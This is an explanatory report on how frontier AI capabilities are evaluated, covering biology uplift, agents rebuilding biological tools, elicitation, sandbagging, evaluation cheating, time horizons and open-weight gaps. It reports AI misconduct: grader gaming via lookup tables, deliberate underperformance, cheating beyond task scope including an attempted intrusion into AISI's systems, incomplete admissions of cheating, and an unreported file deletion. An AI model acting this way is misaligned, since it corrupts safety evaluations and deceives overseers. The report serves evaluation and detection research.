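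*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at that task. Participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set before starting the laboratory work. In the original analysis, 56 people with models appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

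This reanalysis is the best evidence that bad advice, as well as poor laboratory skills, held people back. It doesn't show that good advice would have raised the success rate to 41%, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current models, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating it as a worst case. But only another laboratory trial could show how much the better advice helps. All the trials described here concern biology, so there is even less evidence about how much models help novices with chemistry.

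### Can AI agents rebuild biological tools?

Uplift trials with novices miss the danger that coding agents can modify or build specialised biological models. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that this blurs a distinction biosecurity researchers used to make between chatbots, which "raise the floor" by helping novices, and specialised models, which "raise the ceiling" by helping experts. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that an agent combined with a biological tool may have abilities that testing each separately would miss.

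Some developers keep the code of their biological tools private, partly to prevent misuse. In October 2026, AISI and SecureBio published a study of whether coding agents could get around this by rebuilding a tool from its published description. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, gave four agents the data needed to train a tool, along with either the abstract of the paper about it or the whole paper. The agents had no internet access and 12 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers then measured:

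fidelity = 100% × (score of the rebuilt tool / score of the original tool)

The table shows the average fidelity over three attempts when agents had the whole paper.

| Tool | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule design (private code, simplest) | 100.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Protein sequence design (public code) | 109.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
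| Protein structure generation (public code, most complex) | 22.8% | 99.6%, by copying known structures | 0% | 18.2% |

All four agents matched the simplest tool, and Opus 5 beat the protein sequence tool. A score above 100% doesn't mean that the new tool was better overall, because the agents could concentrate on the one measure that was scored. For the molecule tool, that measure was the share of outputs that were chemically valid, which doesn't measure whether the molecules would be useful.

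No agent convincingly rebuilt the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol got a high score by returning known protein structures from a lookup table instead of building a tool that could generate new ones. The time limit may explain some of the failures, since the original training code also scored 0% after 12 hours. SecureBio later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without safeguards, scored 77.9% to 106.6% across these tasks. Because an agent can score well with a shortcut like Sol's, evaluators need to inspect what it built before treating such a score as success.

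Remembering the original work may also have helped the agents. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found possible signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts at the protein sequence tool, but in only 3 of 24 at the molecule tool. The molecule result is therefore better evidence that keeping code private offers limited protection, although it comes from a single, relatively simple tool.

Each attempt to rebuild a biological AI tool cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool, so an attacker could try many times and keep the best result. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) points out that rebuilding could undermine safeguards that depend on restricting access to a tool. But the agents were given the training data, which an outsider might not be able to get. Restricting access to sensitive data may therefore still work where withholding code does not. AISI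 has separately studied filtering such data out of a model's training.

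## Why can a test score be too low or too high?

A test score depends on both the model and how evaluators run the test. For example, GPT-5.5 achieved a full exploit on ExploitBench with OpenAI's own coding tool but not with the standard set-up. A score is too low when the model could have done better with more help, more time or fewer restrictions, or when it deliberately underperformed. A score is too high when the model gets credit for something other than the skill under test, such as looking up the answer. For safety, a score that is too low is usually the worse mistake, because a developer may then release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

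### Elicitation

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find a password hidden in a program. In an ordinary chat, the model can only suggest commands and guess their output. If the evaluator gives it a command line, it can run the program, read the error message and try something else, so the same model may then succeed. Elicitation means finding the set-up that brings out a model's best performance.

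AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists common techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to plan, give it tools, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. They can also build a scaffold, a program that feeds the model the results of its actions and guides it from one step to the next. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more computation in training. METR (2024) also recommended giving the model at least some extra training in following instructions and using tools, though it described its advice as reasoned guesses that it had not yet tested.

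| Method | What it can reveal | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Skills that unclear instructions hide | Anyone with access to the model |
| Tools and a scaffold | Whether the model can act on what it knows and recover from errors | Anyone with access, though a good scaffold takes skill to build |
| More attempts or a larger token budget | What persistence adds | Anyone who can pay |
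| Further training | Skills the model has but does not normally show | The developer, or anyone if the model is open-weight |
| A version that rarely refuses | Skills that refusal training hides | The developer and testers it chooses, or anyone able to retrain an open-weight model |
| Classifiers switched off | What the model would do with requests that a filter normally blocks | The developer and testers it trusts |

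AISI is one of those trusted testers. In a cyber evaluation in July 2026, AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents access to the open internet, since a human attacker would have it too. AISI pointed out that the public does not get the models in this condition. Testers who have only the public version can try a jailbreak, but the jailbreak may affect how well the model performs.

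Some low scores have simpler technical causes. AISI warns that bugs in a test can stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise manage, and a pass rate alone does not reveal this. The same model may also have materially different abilities depending on which company runs it, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. For instance, a company may have compressed the model to save money or set it up wrongly. Evaluators usually find such problems by reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test.

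### What evaluators should report

In its protocol, AISI asks its researchers to run a pilot study before the full experiment and to start from a suitable baseline, so that they can tell how much each technique adds. They report results in a common format and include the techniques that failed. This saves colleagues from repeating the failures and shows anyone judging an inability argument how hard the evaluators tried.

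The International Network's guide, which builds on this protocol, adds that evaluators should record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. They should state whether safeguards were on or off and justify the choice. If they tried to jailbreak the model, they should describe the method and its effect.

Elicitation can also push a score too high. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, and an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts. The prompts will score about 30% on average, but the best of them will score about 50% by luck. An evaluator who reports that score will overstate the model's success rate by about 20 percentage points.

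To prevent this, the Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the total, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The Network calls mixing these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. However, the final score is much less precise when it is based on so few tasks. A suite of 95 tasks, the size of AISI's, would leave only 19 to 28 for it. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large set of tasks can reserve a smaller share for tuning.

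### More attempts

If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The lower figure describes a single try, and the higher one describes an attacker who can keep trying at no extra risk.

But a model could average 10% on a set of tasks by solving one task in ten every time and never solving the rest. Its score would then stay at 10% even with ten attempts at each task. Readers can distinguish the two cases only if evaluators publish results for individual tasks.

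Repeated attempts also help more when the user can tell which one worked. A hacker knows at once whether an exploit has given them access to the target machine, but a novice with ten plans for a laboratory experiment has no quick way to tell which one would work.

### Larger token budgets

A model can spend more time on one attempt instead of starting again. Evaluators usually cap the length of an attempt with a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write. Until recently the cap made little difference, because models tended to lose track of a long task or fail to recover from an early mistake.

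That changed with the models released from about November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes tests by AISI and Irregular in early 2026. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what they could do.

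Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add roughly 5.4 points. A developer who saw only the 5% result might conclude that the model was well below a capability threshold.

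An attacker could afford these budgets. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a $10 attempt works 30% of the time, a success costs about $33. On difficult tasks, cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

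*More compute, more capability*, a follow-up study AISI published in July 2026, explains why small token budgets especially hide an agent's ability to do the most difficult tasks. The tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

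The token budget also affects estimates of time horizons. For the best models, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes an expert 12 hours, according to AISI.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a small budget also makes progress look slower. AISI found that the trend in time horizons over the past year's models was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons seemed to double every five months with the small budget, for example, they would double about every three months with the larger one.

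AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit to compare models over time, because without it recent models solve so many of the tasks that their horizons can't be calculated. The limit is sensible for this purpose, but a model may be able to do more than its score under the limit suggests.

Extra tokens raise scores on some tests much more than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared performance at the token budgets other evaluators typically use with performance at much larger ones. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on a set of difficult mathematics problems and on a broad set of expert questions. They rose by only about 0.3 points on medical questions and on a software engineering test that already had a large token budget. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds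 on what the models can do.

AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. They would therefore help less with laboratory advice, where the check is an experiment that may take weeks. Evaluators can also create an artificial check by telling the model whether each answer is right. On the expert questions, a larger token budget raised scores by 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The higher figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because someone asking a real question doesn't already know the answer. The feedback is less artificial for hacking, where a model can test whether an exploit works.

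### Sandbagging

Everything so far assumes that the model is trying to pass. A model that sandbags may fail a test it could pass, and the failure may look like a real lack of ability. The model might do this to hide a dangerous ability from its evaluators, but a developer can also cause sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a dishonest developer could train a model to fail, and that a careless one could cause hidden underperformance by accident, for example through a shallow attempt to make the model forget dangerous knowledge.

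AISI searched records of its past tests for overt signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found none, although some models had recognised that they were being tested and some had avoided tasks without openly refusing. This is only moderately reassuring, because a model that is good at sandbagging might leave no overt signs.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether evaluators could catch a model that was hiding its abilities. A red team prepared five models for a blue team to examine. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless their instructions contained a hidden trigger, which let the red team prove that they still had the ability. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises.

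The other three models did not deliberately underperform, but the red team had made them look odd. One sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and another overused double negatives. The third was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model with suspiciously low scores.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study the five models without training them. It correctly suspected Oak but misclassified the other four. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. This time it caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but it no longer suspected Oak, so it classified two of the five correctly.

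AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* counts ten methods, including some that the researchers tried only after the teams knew the answers.

| Approach | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Studying what the model writes | Reading transcripts; special prompts; sampling text in the voice of a user | Could not reliably separate sandbaggers from honest models |
| Studying activity inside the model | Probes for deception; probes for sandbagging; adding noise; sparse autoencoders, which break the activity into simpler features | Some promise, but the odd habits caused false alarms, and the blue team used only the deception probes during the game |
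| Training on the test itself | Showing the model correct solutions to tasks from the test | One example restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but some honest models improved too |
| Other training | Correct solutions to different tests; training against refusals | Unreliable, and models that sandbagged selectively could defeat it |

A probe is a simple program that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. The deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

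Training a model on the test itself was the most useful way to detect sandbagging. Cedar's score jumped after a single example, which was good evidence that it already had the ability, since one example can hardly teach a new skill. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, but later analysis suggests it would have caught Oak there. A jump does not prove sandbagging, though, because models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too.

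Evaluators can train a model on correct examples as a precaution, even if they don't suspect it of underperforming on purpose. This requires permission to train the model, which outside testers often lack. It also requires correct solutions, which may not be available for an open-ended task such as finding a flaw nobody knows about. Detecting deliberate underperformance is still useful when training removes it, because a model that hides its abilities may be deceptive in other ways.

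The exercise cannot show how often real evaluators would miss a sandbagging model. It involved one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier practice round. The red team had also trained the models to underperform, and a model that chose on its own to sandbag might resist retraining more. But it might also reveal its plan by writing it out.

A model can sandbag selectively only if it recognises when it is being tested. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in a sealed-off test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. The International Network asks evaluators to report whenever a model writes that it thinks it is being tested. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such a statement is weak evidence that the model was unaware.

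### Leaked answers and unintended solutions

A score can be too high because the model saw the answers in training, as may have happened when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. A model can also find answers during the test, which Hamin and Edelman, two researchers at CAISI, call solution contamination. They distinguish this from grader gaming, in which a model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. In November 2025 they published the results of searching CAISI's old transcripts for both.

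In Cybench, the public set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 and o3 sometimes looked up published solutions online. CAISI also found that it had left one of the hidden flags in a configuration file that the agents could open. In CVE-Bench, the model has to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but for some tasks the grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding, and several models just overloaded it. Overloading a server is a real but crude attack, and it doesn't show whether the model could exploit the flaw.

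Models cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, they used leaked answers in 0.1% of runs and gamed the grader in 0.2%. These rates are too low to change most comparisons between models, but a few badly designed tasks produced much of the cheating on CVE-Bench and would have distorted any score based mainly on them. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were far more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

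Cutting off the internet removes the easiest source of leaked answers, and the International Network recommends it for tasks that don't need access. But AISI sometimes leaves the internet on because real attackers have it, so evaluators have to choose between making a test realistic and keeping its answers secure. Some models do far more than search the web. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI hosting site Hugging Face to find test answers, an incident METR (2026) investigated.

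### AISI's study of cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measured how often models try to cheat unprompted in its hacking exercises. The exercises permit attacks only within a defined scope. AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside that scope or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

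The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* uses AISI's charts to report how often each of the five models tried to cheat: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4's rate is based on 67 of 475 runs and has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way from chance alone, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and thinks training methods matter more.

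The models searched for solutions online, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for answers. AISI had set up one exercise wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. In that exercise, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off AISI's security alarm but did no damage.

AISI used a second language model to detect the cheating by reading each run's reasoning and actions. It checked this monitor against examples that people had identified and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. The monitor may still have missed some cases, so the rates are lower bounds. CAISI also uses AI to review transcripts, because reading them all by hand takes too long and spot checks can miss rare behaviour.

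When asked about their cheating, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

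The effect of cheating on a score depends on how evaluators count the runs in which it succeeds. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 runs but cheats in 10 of those 60. Its score is 60% if the evaluator accepts every success, 50% if cheating counts as failure, and about 56% if the evaluator discards the 10 runs (50 out of 90). Even the 50% score could be too low, because the model might have solved some of the 10 tasks honestly if it had kept trying, or too high, because the evaluator may have missed other cases of cheating.

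AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. Evaluators may not have time for this review when a developer is about to release a model. Cheating can also make a whole evaluation unreliable, and AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In a hacking test, cheating is also a sign of ability. A model that breaks into the evaluation system has shown that it can attack a system nobody asked it to attack, and a real intruder would not stay within the scope of an exercise either. Evaluators should leave a success gained this way out of the score for the original task, but they should consider the break-in when judging how dangerous the model is.

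### Gray Swan's test of ordinary work

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives agents ordinary tasks instead of hacking exercises. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

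| | AISI, July 2026 | Gray Swan, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | Hacking exercises with a defined scope | Ordinary work |
| **What the rate counts** | Runs with at least one detected attempt to cheat | Runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios |
| **Lowest rates** | Mythos Preview 7.8%, Opus 4.7 9.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both 4.1% |
| **Higher rates** | GPT-5.5 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, GPT-5.4 14.1% | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

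The two columns cover different tasks, so they don't show that OpenAI's models now cheat far less than they did in the summer. A model ordered to attack something may be less able to tell where its permission ends than one that is tidying up files. Gray Swan's test is best read as a propensity test. It shows that current models behave very differently at work, which gives evaluators a reason to check some models' transcripts with special care. It doesn't show how much cheating has inflated any model's score on a dangerous capability.

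### Whose abilities does the best score describe?

One objection to thorough elicitation is that a high score may reflect the evaluators' skill as much as the threat from ordinary users. Few criminals have a frontier model with its classifiers turned off, a scaffold built by specialists and a grader that signals when the model has succeeded. AISI notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. The biology trials give the objection some support, since novices often did worse with a model's help than the model did alone.

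The main reply is that evaluators need to know the most a model can do before they can decide what protections it needs. If a model fails a test with the classifiers on, that doesn't show what it could do if someone jailbroke or stole it. Users also tend to catch up with evaluators. They have months after a release to improve their prompts and scaffolds, the price of tokens falls, and a developer cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

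Even the best score shows only that the model can do at least this well, and someone with more money or a better idea may get more out of it. This further weakens the objection, because thorough elicitation may still understate what a well-funded government could achieve with the same model.

The best score is the right one for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, but it isn't a forecast of harm. To estimate how many people could misuse a model now, evaluators also need results from the version and budget those people would have. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends reporting performance across a range of budgets for this reason. High-budget results indicate what well-resourced groups could do, and low-budget results indicate how accessible the ability is to everyone else.

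AISI now tests models at several token budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra tokens stop helping a model complete new tasks. Until evaluators know where that point is, a failure on a long task may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

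## How are models compared, and how fast are they improving?

A success rate depends on how hard the tasks are as well as on how good the model is, so scores from different tests are a poor way to compare models. Evaluators therefore use two broader scales. A time horizon compares a model with human experts, and an aggregate score combines many test results into one number.

### Time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 for software tasks, and AISI applies the same idea to hacking. Evaluators first determine how long each task takes a human expert. METR usually pays professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AISI has timed experts on more than a third of its narrow cyber tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest.

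The evaluators then run a model on every task and fit a logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original version as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, p is the chance of success, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. The time horizon at a success rate q is the value of t at which the curve reaches q:

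t_q = 2^[(α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β]

Suppose a model has even odds of completing a task that takes an expert an hour, and those odds halve each time the task length doubles (β ≈ 0.69).

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. AISI mostly reports the 80% figure, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

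A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

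METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. By the same reasoning, checking 1,000 companies for the same simple weakness is a short task, even though it would take one person weeks. A model with a modest time horizon could therefore be dangerous to many poorly protected targets.

### Doubling times

To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubles every eight months, which means it grows about 2.8-fold a year (2^(12/8)). In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year (2^(12/4.7)). A 16-minute horizon would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the first rate and about 94 minutes at the second.

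AISI describes this as an acceleration. Part of the change may come from a better estimate of the same period, since the February figure covers models from late 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. The curve is also based on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends in spring 2026. In May, AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The trend is also steeper at larger token budgets, so the 4.7-month figure partly reflects the small budget AISI used.

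Other groups have reached similar figures. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. AISI has also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
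|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber (November 2025) | Not stated | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber (February 2026) | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's results, software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The recent estimates are close enough to make a doubling time of four to six months credible for that period. They aren't fully independent, though, because all three groups use the same method on many of the same models.

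The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every expert were twice as fast as METR thought, every horizon would halve, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and bias the trend.

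The same growth in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's 228 software tasks are for AI models and found almost no increase in difficulty between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If difficulty also barely rises over some range of task lengths in AISI's cyber tasks, a model whose horizon crosses that range will seem to have improved more than it has.

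METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. This weakness in judgment probably matters less for hacking, where success is easy to check, than for research.

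### CAISI's aggregate score

Time horizons require human times, which are expensive to collect. CAISI instead uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. CAISI treats models as the students and test tasks as the questions. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula for the chance that model i solves task j:

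pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If a model's ability, θᵢ, equals a task's difficulty, δⱼ, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI converts ability into points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, as in chess ratings. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 9), a model 400 points higher has about a 53% chance (10 to 9), and one 800 points higher has about a 92% chance (100 to 9).

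In May 2026, CAISI published scores covering five subjects, including cyber. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it would have about a 61% chance on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10% of the time. CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber alone, using results from ExploitBench, its own capture-the-flag set, and two older tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench.

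A single score works well only if models that are better at one kind of task also tend to be better at the others. CAISI's results include an exception, in which Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57% to 41% but trailed it on the capture-the-flag set by 66% to 71%. The second gap is small enough to be partly chance, but AISI has found a similar pattern in its own suites, where newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks. An aggregate score is a useful summary of general progress, but a government worried about browser exploits should look at the browser results.

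Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that statisticians developed the standard item response theory tools for human exams, whereas AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers and far more questions. The test-takers, which are AI models, may also cluster at certain ability levels instead of spreading evenly.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

AISI and CAISI used several of these measures together in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to make its parameters public. To compare the models' abilities fairly, they tested the American ones with their classifiers and similar protections off.

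The table combines their results with more precise ExploitBench percentages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the leading American models.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
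| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Completed attacks in The Last Ones | None | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

The ExploitBench score is the share of milestones a model reached, so Kimi K3's 32.2% does not mean it exploited a third of the flaws. It made progress on many of them but never reached the most severe outcome. Small differences in this score deserve little weight, since CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a different score, 21.4%, in a report two weeks earlier. The 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is far too large to be explained by such variation.

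Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, which proves that it can carry out the whole attack without help, at least on a small, undefended network to which it already has access. This result is much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed, because it is compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 40% (95% confidence interval). That range overlaps with the range for a model that succeeded six times, so the completed attacks alone do not firmly separate the two models. The average step reached is better evidence of a gap because it also reflects how far each model got in its failed attempts.

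Kimi K3's aggregate cyber score was especially uncertain. Moonshot's model was awkward to host, so UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests and based the score on ExploitBench alone. They therefore gave it a wider confidence interval than the other models' scores, which drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. All 41 ExploitBench tasks concern one component of one browser, so the score could understate the general hacking ability of a model with a particular weakness there. A large error of this kind is less likely because Kimi K3 also fell well short of the American models on the range.

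Kimi K3 did better on general tests than on hacking. The Decoder suggests this could be because Moonshot trained the model on the outputs of Claude Fable, as an American official had alleged. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about exploits. The scores fit this explanation but are not evidence that the allegation is true, since a company that put less effort into hacking would get similar scores.

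### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Kimi K3's result also helps evaluators estimate how long defenders have to prepare before open-weight models match the best closed ones. Evaluators find the closed model whose results are most similar to the open-weight model's and count the months between the two releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate is based on two comparisons. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has few ranges.

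AISI probably underrates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. They may also have a price advantage. A range attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was clearly weaker on the range, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

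The estimate depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the best American models. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones, found a gap of about eight months across all subjects. Developers may choose tests that suit their model, and public tasks can end up in training data. In cyber alone, CAISI and AISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was close to Opus 4.6. Barry later put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index.

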